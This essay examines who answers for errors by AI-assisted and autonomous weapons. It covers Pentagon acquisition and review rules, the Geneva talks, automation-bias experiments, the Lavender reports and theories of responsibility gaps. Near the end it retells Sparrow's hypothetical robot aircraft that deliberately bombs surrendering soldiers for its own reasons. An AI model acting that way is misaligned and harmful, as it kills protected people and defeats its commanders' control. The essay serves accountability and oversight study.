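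Whether anyone orders the right tests depends on the programme office, the team that manages a purchase. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Pentagon's rules for such offices under the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main procedure for buying software. They worked through the pathway's planning phase on paper for an invented targeting system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator. They did the same for an ordinary flight-planning program to distinguish problems specific to AI from vagueness that affects all software.

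The exercise had five episodes, including obtaining data, designing tests and setting the limits of human oversight. In each, Lugo and Davis looked for guidance on five concerns, including human oversight, and rated it explicit, partial or absent. Guidance was explicit if it contained a direct mandate, assigned a role, set a trigger for a decision or specified what a document must contain. It was partial if a relevant document existed but was too general for different offices to apply the same way.

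The study found that the pathway covers human oversight only in part. The rules on oversight are spread over supplementary documents rather than built into the plans that an office must produce, so offices rely on their own inconsistent interpretations. Guidance on retraining a model and detecting when its performance has drifted was weak or missing. These findings are based on the researchers' reading of the documents, not on observation of real purchases. They can therefore show gaps in the rules but not how often those gaps affect a programme, since an experienced manager might address the missing points without being told to.

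A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, suggests that not all Pentagon AI projects follow the department's principles for responsible AI. It questioned ten officials, each working on a different project, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The principles are set out only in a memo, and the unit that helps teams apply them had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

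### The lawyer who reviews the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify who within the state must carry out the review or oblige the state to publish it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

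Reviewers assess a weapon by its normal or expected use, as Singapore's delegate noted in the debates recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The lawyer who cleared the drone could therefore be asked what use the army had described and whether the test results supported the conclusion. If the army had described a desert front without civilians and the commander then flew the drone over a farming valley, the lawyer could defend the clearance by pointing to that description, which would leave the commander with more to explain. Software updates can also weaken the review by changing what the drone recognises after the lawyer has signed.

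The Pentagon has shortened these reviews for systems that shoot down drones. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 under which lawyers should generally finish within ten days of receiving the information they need, and parts of the department should share completed reviews. These terms, and a statement that the memorandum authorises no violation of law, appear in *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the official announcement. Ten days may be enough to review a jammer aimed at drones. Sharing reviews is riskier because a second unit may rely on a clearance that assumed different surroundings, much as one Australian department relied on another's assurance about averaging.

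### The officials who approve it

An autonomous weapon that falls under the directive's senior review needs two rounds of approval in addition to the ordinary weapons review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, it needs the same approvals, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need".

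All three officials must agree, so any one of them can stop the drone. An inquiry could ask them what evidence they had seen, what limits they had imposed and, if there was a waiver, why the need was urgent. It would be harder to establish who was answerable for the approval itself, because each official could say that the other two were better placed to notice the problem with civilian radars.

Congress is the obvious body for these officials to answer to. It requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, and it must be notified of waivers. Outsiders learn much less. DefenseScoop writes that the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

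Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum assigns responsibility by name more clearly than most rules of this kind, but the responsibility is for delay. It gives each obstacle to approval a responsible owner and a deadline. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a special task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A request left unanswered for 30 days goes to the secretary's front office. The announced rules don't require a signed explanation for an approval. Slow approval can cost lives when drones are attacking a base, and somebody should answer for it. But an official who has to justify every refusal and no approval will tend to approve. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

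### Commanders and operators

The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The department must give them training and written procedures that explain what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The two duties are connected because what people were told about a weapon affects who must answer for its use. A commander whose manual warned that the drone confused weather radars with military ones has to explain why he chose that valley. If the manual contained no warning, most of the questions go to the testers and the approving officials.

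The operator answers for less, namely whether he entered the right area and time limit, and whether he stopped the drone when he had a reason and a means to do so. If the drone had no radio link after launch, listing him as its supervisor during the flight would be misleading.

American targeting doctrine, the guidance on how the forces choose what to attack, may shift more work from operators to commanders. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision approved in April 2026 and obtained by Bloomberg. The revision predicts that today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, will give way to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it does not supply. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical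 operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, since the Pentagon's is about the present and the revision's is about the future. But an operator trained to approve each attack has a different job from one trained to watch for mistakes, and the army would have to rewrite what it expects of operators.

The administration promised clear lines of accountability under the chain of command in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (June 2026). According to Small Wars Journal's summary, the memorandum makes commanders at every level personally accountable. The obligations listed in that summary are that AI must not censor speech, embed ideological bias or enable unauthorised surveillance, and none of them covers striking the wrong target.

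### A British comparison

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024 on dependable AI. It covers AI across defence, including software that only advises, whereas the American directive is limited to weapons. It requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee their projects' compliance with the ministry's ethical principles. One of those principles is that human responsibility for an AI system must be clearly established, along with how people control it throughout its life.

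An inspector who wanted to know why a British targeting program had no plan for human control could therefore ask an identifiable officer. However, that officer's duty covers a whole portfolio and would not make him the person who chose the valley. Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires the Article 36 review, so it cannot abolish that obligation by rewriting its own policy.

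### What states agreed in Geneva

National rules of this kind differ widely, and many states have published none. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems in Geneva spent three years seeking common rules and adopted a set of elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. In its December 2025 draft, the group wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. Under that draft, states would have to operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, have a human assess the legal obligations, and ensure that they could deactivate a weapon in time or that it would neutralise itself. They would also have to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon could make on its own.

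The draft's section on accountability was firmer. Under it, states "must ensure individual accountability" for the use of these weapons in accordance with their existing obligations, including through a responsible chain of human command. They must also have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have been unlawful. The draft left each state to decide which individual would be held accountable, and it did not require investigators to be independent of the forces they investigate.

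The adopted elements refer to "control and human judgment", reversing the earlier "human judgment and control". Delegates argued at length about the change. Israel objected that the earlier wording could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates, when people might exercise their judgement earlier, through its design, settings and mission planning. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful. Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Panama wanted to keep human control in the text, arguing that without it nobody could determine who was legally responsible for a war crime.

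The Red Cross took a position between these. In its view, the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack by anticipating and limiting them, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. Nobody would have to watch the radar-hunting drone's flight, as long as someone had made sure beforehand that it would find only lawful targets in that valley during those two hours.

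Other changes during the final week could matter more in practice than the order of the words. The chair's revised proposals no longer mentioned the number of attacks, and the Red Cross, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to restore it. The December draft had listed things that states "should ensure", but the new list included measures that they "can" take. Bangladesh warned that this risked making essential safeguards optional. The Red Cross also asked for the return of an earlier rule that allowed the weapons to be used only against military objectives by nature, such as tanks and missile launchers. That rule excluded civilian objects that become targets because of how an enemy uses them.

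Those proposals were still under negotiation, so they do not prove what the final text left out. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria later confirmed that the group had deleted "important paragraphs" and that a few delegations had introduced partly fundamental changes at the last minute, but it did not list them. The chair's summary at the same meeting suggests another change. In December the standard had been compliance with international law in general, and the law of armed conflict in particular, but in September the chair described it as compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. Israel had resisted including obligations from other areas of law, while Bangladesh had wanted to include human rights and state responsibility.

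Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating for the record how it interpreted the elements. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, it said that they create no new legal obligations and do not require constant direct human control. It said the word "must" in the text only reflects duties that each state already has, and Türkiye, like the United States, is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It added that nothing in the elements should oblige anyone to share source code or training data, which an investigator would want after a misidentification.

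#### The two-year mandate

The elements then went to a review conference of the treaty's members, which ended on 21 November 2026. Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion would resolve nothing and that the elements should be the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, in a working paper published before the group's last session. Türkiye opposed any step towards a binding treaty.

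The United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument, and the conference chair proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol. The states agreed to two years but did not commit to a binding result. According to the newsletter Banner & Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, which draws on press reports, they are to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument. Since each member can block a consensus, Russia or the United States alone could prevent a binding rule. Until at least 2028, if anyone is assigned responsibility for a weapon, it will be through national policy.

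### Testing an allocation on paper

Anyone judging one of these allocations should look at the decisions before the organisation chart. For the drone, the decisions include accepting the supplier's product, declaring the tests sufficient, certifying that the weapon is legal, approving it for service, choosing the valley and the hours, launching it, and stopping it in flight. They also include whether to install an update and whether to ground the drones after a mistake, which are easy to forget because they come after the approval. Each decision needs one named person who can refuse, though others may advise or hold a veto.

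By this measure, the American rules do well on the choice of valley, which belongs to a commander. They do less well on approval for service, where any of three people can refuse but none is individually answerable for agreeing. The department could fix this by making one of them responsible for the decision and letting the other two keep their vetoes. The rules are weakest on updates. The directive requires new tests when the system's operation changes, but Lugo and Davis found little direction on what should trigger retraining, so an engineer may end up deciding alone that a change is too small to mention. An official can hardly order the drones grounded if nobody is monitoring them.

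A job description will nearly always seem to grant authority to refuse, so that authority also needs checking against what happens after a refusal. The authority is real if the weapon stays in storage until someone deals with the objection. It is much weaker if the request passes to a more willing office, or if only the person who refused has to explain their decision. The same check applies to the supplier, whose objections count for little after the contract is signed unless it obliges someone in the department to answer them.

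The record should give a name and a date for each decision, since officers change posts every few years and the Robodebt officials had left before anyone could discipline them. Before the first flight, the people named should also be asked separately about one plausible mistake. For example, the tester, the lawyer and the commander could each be asked whose job it was to find out whether civilian weather radars operate in the valley. The job has not been assigned if each of them names one of the others.

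## Checking whether a supervisor can detect and stop an error

An officer who reviews targets may decide on each one or only approve what the software proposes. In both cases the file ends with an approval, a name and a time, so to tell the two apart, someone has to examine the conditions in which the officer worked.

### What a supervisor needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring fails if the relevant information is unavailable, or if the supervisor overlooks or misreads it. Intervention fails if the supervisor lacks the permission, skill or willingness to act, or if no available action would work in the time left. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar for researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre.

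To detect and stop an error, someone who reviews targets needs independent information, time, training, authority to refuse, and a working means to stop the system. Suppose software flags a wholesale vegetable market as an ammunition store because lorries arrive there at night. The reviewer sees a satellite image, a database entry and a confidence score of 94 per cent. If the software computed the score from the image, the score is not additional evidence. Independent information would be something the software neither used nor selected, such as drone footage from that morning or the opinion of an analyst who knows the town.

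A reviewer with five minutes per target can't use footage that takes forty minutes to arrive, even if the manual allows it. Training has to cover the software's typical mistakes as well as how to operate it. For example, a reviewer who knows that the software confuses markets with depots will look for stalls. Gaube and colleagues also recommend feedback on past outcomes, but this is hard to provide in a war because the army may never learn what was in a building it has destroyed.

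A reviewer's authority depends partly on their superiors. According to the framework, productivity targets that reward quick acceptance can undermine oversight. A reviewer whose commander expects a hundred targets by evening keeps the same written authority but has less reason to use it. A refusal or a recall must also reach whoever is about to fire. Meeting one of these needs does not make up for failing to meet another. For example, an hour of study won't reveal the market if every document on the screen comes from the same mistaken entry.

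A reviewer who sees one target at a time also can't easily notice that the software misclassifies markets everywhere. Gaube and colleagues therefore want other people to examine results in bulk and have the power to retrain or redesign the system. They also want compliance officers to enforce the rules that apply to it.

The framework was applied to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's role showed that responsibility might become diffused between two designated overseers. The exercise tested whether the framework helps people think through a design, but did not measure whether supervisors then caught more errors.

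### The arithmetic of review

These needs are hard to meet when there are many targets. In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One reviewer working without a break would have 86 seconds for each. With 20 reviewers always on duty, each target would get about 29 minutes of one reviewer's time, but covering the day in eight-hour shifts would take 60 people, with no allowance for illness.

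Volumes like this may already occur. Forbes BiH's *Izraelski sistem identifikovao 850.000 navodnih meta u dvije godine rata u Gazi*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, describes a presentation in which the Israeli arms maker Elbit Systems credited its Tzayad command system with 850,000 real-time intelligence targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, a little over 1,000 a day. Elbit later said the figure covered operational data and system activity, not actual enemy targets or attacks. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, said nobody could examine 1,000 targets a day for risks to civilians and that even 50 a day was hard to do well. The Elbit executive who gave the presentation said a human makes the final decision on every attack.

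Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets are wrong. If one person checks each target and catches 30 per cent of the errors, 70 wrong targets get through. Suppose reviewers also mistakenly reject 5 per cent of the 900 correct targets, or 45. The army then attacks 925 targets, of which 7.6 per cent are wrong. Without any review, 10 per cent would have been wrong.

The obvious remedy is a second signature, but its value varies a great deal.

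| Who checks the 100 wrong targets | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 30% | 70 |
| One reviewer who catches 50% | 50 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 50%, with independent checks | 25 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 50%, relying on the same faulty record | 50 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 30%, with independent checks | 49 |

If one reviewer catches 50 of 100 errors, the number a second reviewer catches depends on why the first missed the rest. If the first was tired or unlucky, the second has a fresh chance and catches half of the remaining 50, so 25 get through. But if the first missed those 50 because they are in the underlying database entry and not visible on the screen, the second will miss them too, and adding a third or fourth reviewer who sees the same screen would not help.

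The lower figure comes from multiplying the two miss rates, 0.5 × 0.5, which is valid only if the two reviewers miss errors independently. Real reviewers share a screen, a manual and often a commander, so most pairs probably fall between 25 and 50.

Reviewers may also take less care when they know that a colleague will check the same target. If this lowers each person's catch rate from 50 to 30 per cent, two reviewers together catch about as many errors as one careful reviewer working alone. With the same 20 people, double review would also cut each check from about 29 minutes to 14.

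Software can also reduce the number of people who see the evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff. Some of those staff would have handled the underlying intelligence and might have noticed an outdated entry, though most were presumably not there to check targets.

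### How readily people accept bad advice

The catch rates in the example are guesses. Experiments give some idea of how people respond when software is wrong, though under much simpler conditions than those in a targeting cell.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to judge a partly hidden aircraft. In most test rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

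Participants with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent among people with some background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. This is a reason to be wary of short introductory courses, although the survey compared people with different levels of background and did not train anyone.

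Their measure counts changes towards good advice as well as bad, so it measures reliance on the adviser, not error. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, which gave them a good reason to take advice.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could work out the right answer from what they saw, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the survey participants in 9.0 per cent. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

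Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description hardly affected the public. It therefore seems useful to tell reviewers how well a system has performed in tests.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the cadets' results, but they do not claim to have shown this. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took part three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more common. The cadets also scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The experiment could not detect omissions, in which a person overlooks a danger because the software raised no alarm.

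The cadets and the public appeared equally reluctant to follow correct advice, and did not follow it in about 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of software. The figure calls for caution because the cadets' 516 trials seem to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and had nothing to change. That count is close to the total number of easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524).

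People have died both when operators relied on a faulty automated system and when they rejected a correct one. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice had favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the USS *Vincennes*'s combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

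Three Dutch experiments seem to contradict the American results. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them more alert to discrimination.

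Much of this conflict comes from different definitions of bias. The Dutch experiments compared how much people defer to a machine and to an expert, while the West Point analysis measured whether they give up a right answer for a wrong one. An official who defers too much to everybody would show strong bias, but only by the West Point measure. That measure is more relevant to targeting, since a wrong strike does the same harm whether the bad advice came from software or a colleague.

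A better system may not make the supervisor more useful either. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. This does not mean that people did better without AI. The losses were in decision tasks. Combining the two also reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, and improved it where the AI was not. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, mentioned by Kahn and colleagues, similarly found that people accepted more errors from consistently accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varied.

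Both aircraft experiments also differ from target review in that participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A reviewer who starts from a list of proposed targets may never form their own judgement to compare with the software's, so automation bias in a targeting cell could be considerably worse than the cadets' figures suggest.

### The claims about Lavender

The best-known figures on reviewers in a real war come from Gaza and are thinly sourced. In April 2024, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had identified as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

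The Conversation makes clear that the claim that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target comes from one officer's description of their own practice. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprints, the officer used that time to check that the marked person was male. This check can reveal that the software has marked a woman, but hardly any other mistake. More time would have made little difference unless the officer had also checked something else, and Abraham's sources said that the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence.

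Ynetnews reports that, according to the sources, the army approved extensive use of Lavender after intelligence staff checked a random sample of its predictions and found 90 per cent of them accurate. Applied to 37,000 people, an error rate of about 10 per cent would mean 3,700 wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily attack all of them. The rate also depends on what the staff counted as an error. Someone with a loose connection to a militant group might count as a correct identification only under a broad definition.

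The army rejected the account on the day it appeared. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives (The Washington Times, 2024). In a reply to The Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence (quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. A few days later, a military spokesman defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024).

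The army has thus confirmed that Lavender exists and that analysts used it, but how carefully they checked its output remains in dispute. The official statements do not refute the testimony, because officers could spend 20 seconds on a target even if a rule required independent examination.

Later work has criticised the data but has not independently measured the reviewers' performance. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Its analysis, as summarised in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, described methods that could link people to armed groups through shared chat groups or repeated changes of phone or address, though people in a bombed territory make such changes to survive. But Human Rights Watch did not have full access to Lavender's inputs.

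Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds for each review was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. If so, an inquiry should start with whoever set that threshold, because the officers who approved individual targets were applying it. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) makes the harsher argument that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

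RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully assess the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to them. The most useful records would show how long each review took, which documents the reviewer opened and how often anyone refused.

### Measures for each need

An army can collect such evidence about its own reviewers, and a forum can ask for it. The simplest way to give reviewers enough time is to limit how many targets one person may review in a shift. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, a reviewer can do 16 in eight hours, and 1,000 targets need 63 shifts. The army should set the limit by timing reviewers on old cases where the truth is known. It also has to make targets over the limit wait, because if they go ahead with a lighter check, only the targets at the front of the queue get a proper one. The evidence for having a limit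 is stronger than the evidence for any particular number, since Bryant's remark about 50 targets a day is a professional judgement, not an experimental result.

The army can make reviewers' information independent by having them record their own judgement before they see the software's and consult at least one source the software did not use. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that designs that encourage independent verification work best against automation bias. Explanations of the software's output can backfire, especially when they are simplistic or hard to follow and the reader knows little about AI.

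To test whether reviewers catch mistakes, someone outside the team can insert false targets (seeded errors) into the queue and count how many the reviewers refuse. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In a targeting queue, a separate safeguard must remove every false target before it can reach a weapon, or a reviewer's mistake could kill someone. Running the test on a copy of the queue is safer, but reviewers may behave differently if they notice it is a copy.

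The more errors are seeded, the more precisely the test measures how many reviewers catch. If they catch 30 per cent of 20 false targets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 per cent, but with 100 false targets the range narrows to roughly 21 to 39. Some of the faults should be in the shared database, so that the test also measures how many errors a second reviewer catches after the first has missed them. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that seeding might also keep reviewers more alert, because the system would no longer seem to be always right. None of the studies above tested this on people who review targets.

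The army can also use seeded errors to test whether training works, by measuring catch rates before a course and again some months later. The cadets' results are encouraging, but the cadets had only a few seconds to look at pictures of aircraft, and West Point teaches far more than a short course could. Trainers should include cases in which the software is right, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error.

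A log of refusals is evidence that reviewers have the authority to refuse. Ordinary technology can produce such records. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) notes that city service systems already generate data on the timing of decisions, approvals and overrides. A low refusal rate could mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewers are passive, so the log should be compared with an independent estimate of the error rate. If about 100 of 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers refused only 20, about 80 wrong targets were approved even if every refusal was correct.

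The log should also record what happened after each refusal, including whether a superior overruled it or another office approved the same target. Commanders could misuse the log to identify reviewers who slow things down, which is a reason to give a copy to an inspector outside the unit. Cities can record overrides, but this does not prove that recording them makes officials more willing to refuse, and the effect in a military hierarchy is unknown.

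Testing the means to stop the system requires a drill. Someone issues an unannounced recall during an exercise and measures how long it takes to reach the weapon, including when the main radio link is down. Elbit's presentation claimed that Tzayad had cut the time needed to provide fire support from 40–50 minutes to 1–7 minutes. If a strike takes seven minutes and a recall takes nine, the supervisor cannot stop the strike once it has begun.

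## Where blame lands, and whether it lands fairly

A supervisor may spot a mistake and order a recall, but the order may arrive too late to prevent a death. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone deserves blame in such cases. Whether anyone receives blame is a separate question, because an inquiry can fault someone who had no control or excuse someone who had a lot of it.

### Learning machines and the loss of control

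The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. It is fair to hold people responsible only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual can predict the result and is responsible for it. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

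Matthias then imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio through a sandstorm. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss. In a second version, the vehicle photographs the terrain, records how easy each type was to cross, and uses this to choose its own route. It falls into a hole again, but this time the technician gave no command. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered on Mars, which nobody could have inspected before launch.

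Matthias thinks errors are unavoidable in machines that learn by trial and error while in use, because they have to try things that fail. Supervision does not help if the machine has better information than its operator or acts too fast for the operator to follow. He concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly answer for some of what they do.

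The argument is weaker for weapons than for Mars vehicles. An army can freeze a weapon's software before use and test that version. Some behaviour remains unpredictable, but the weapon no longer does the learning that most of Matthias's examples depend on. An army can also decide not to buy the weapon. People can be to blame for releasing a machine even when they are not to blame for its individual errors. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, even if nobody could have predicted when it would strand a passenger.

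By 2023, Matthias was emphasizing power more than prediction. He told The Irish Times (2023) that the way to close the gap was to confront the largest technology companies and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". The people he describes could answer for harm, but nobody compels them to, which is a failure of accountability rather than a gap in blame.

### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

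Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft acts for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error or confused orders. A human pilot who acted on the same reasons would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does so.

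He believes the answer determines whether armies may use such weapons at all. In his view, an army fights justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and an army that kills without this treats its enemies "like vermin". He accepts that accidents for which nobody is responsible happen in war, but he objects to weapons that typically produce them.

Sparrow begins with the programmers. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army took on the risk. A machine that learns may also make choices that its programmers did not encourage and could not predict. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

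The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow grants that this account is good enough for existing weapons, but he argues that it fails as a weapon takes over more of the choice of target, because the officer's orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it. At some point, a court would be punishing the officer for a decision he did not make.

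The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that to punish a machine, people would have to make it suffer, and in a way that would leave them feeling they owed it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. A machine that did would count as a moral person, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would gain nothing.

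Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that adults don't fully control them but are too young to be held responsible for what they do. He argues that an army using such weapons must either hold no one responsible for the deaths they cause or punish an officer unfairly.

Sparrow's argument is about future machines, but he thinks a version of it applies when a person makes the final decision. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides to fire, but bases that decision on the software's classification. An officer who reviews a ranked list of targets is in much the same position.

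### Answering for a risk

The step about the commander is the most disputable in Sparrow's argument, and it depends on what a commander must control to be blamed fairly. Sparrow requires control over the particular choice of target, while most of his critics think control over the risk of a bad choice is enough.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) argue that Sparrow's child-soldier comparison undermines his own argument. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller think Kony and the adult lieutenants who helped him are clearly responsible for the people those children killed. They reason that it is negligent to give a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it, and that whoever does so is responsible for the outcome.

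This settles cases in which an army deploys a weapon it knows to be unreliable, but not those in which the weapon has passed sensible tests. For those cases, Simpson and Müller borrow from engineering. A regulator requires a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, and engineers build it to that standard. Simpson and Müller call this required degree of reliability the tolerance level. If the bridge collapses because the concrete contained too much sand, the engineers are to blame. If a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys it, perhaps nobody is, because the extra money needed for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

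For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets its tolerance level. Simpson and Müller's example is an antimalarial drug that may cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000. Similarly, if an army tolerates one wrong strike in 1,000 from its targeting software, two in 2,000 would be no evidence against anybody. Nine would be evidence, because a weapon that met the standard would make nine or more wrong strikes in only about one in 4,000 campaigns of that size. A court that hears one case at a time can't make this comparison, and neither can an army that doesn't count its wrong strikes.

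Matthias had dismissed such statistics because a good average does not rule out the next error, but somebody chose that average. Simpson and Müller conclude that there may be a gap in blame, because a particular death may be nobody's fault, though the people who deploy the weapon remain responsible for it. They regard the fair distribution of risk as the central moral question, and their comparison of a weapon to a bridge is weakest on this point. People who drive over a bridge benefit from it and belong to the society that set the standard, whereas a family living beside a suspected ammunition store had no say in the figure of one in 1,000.

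Wood (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, defends in more practical terms the commander's control over off-the-loop systems, which nobody can guide or stop after launch. He compares them to a thermostat. Someone who sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit controls the room's temperature without touching the heating again, even if the thermostat adjusts itself in complicated ways. He argues that a weapon can likewise carry out its user's will if the user sets its limits beforehand.

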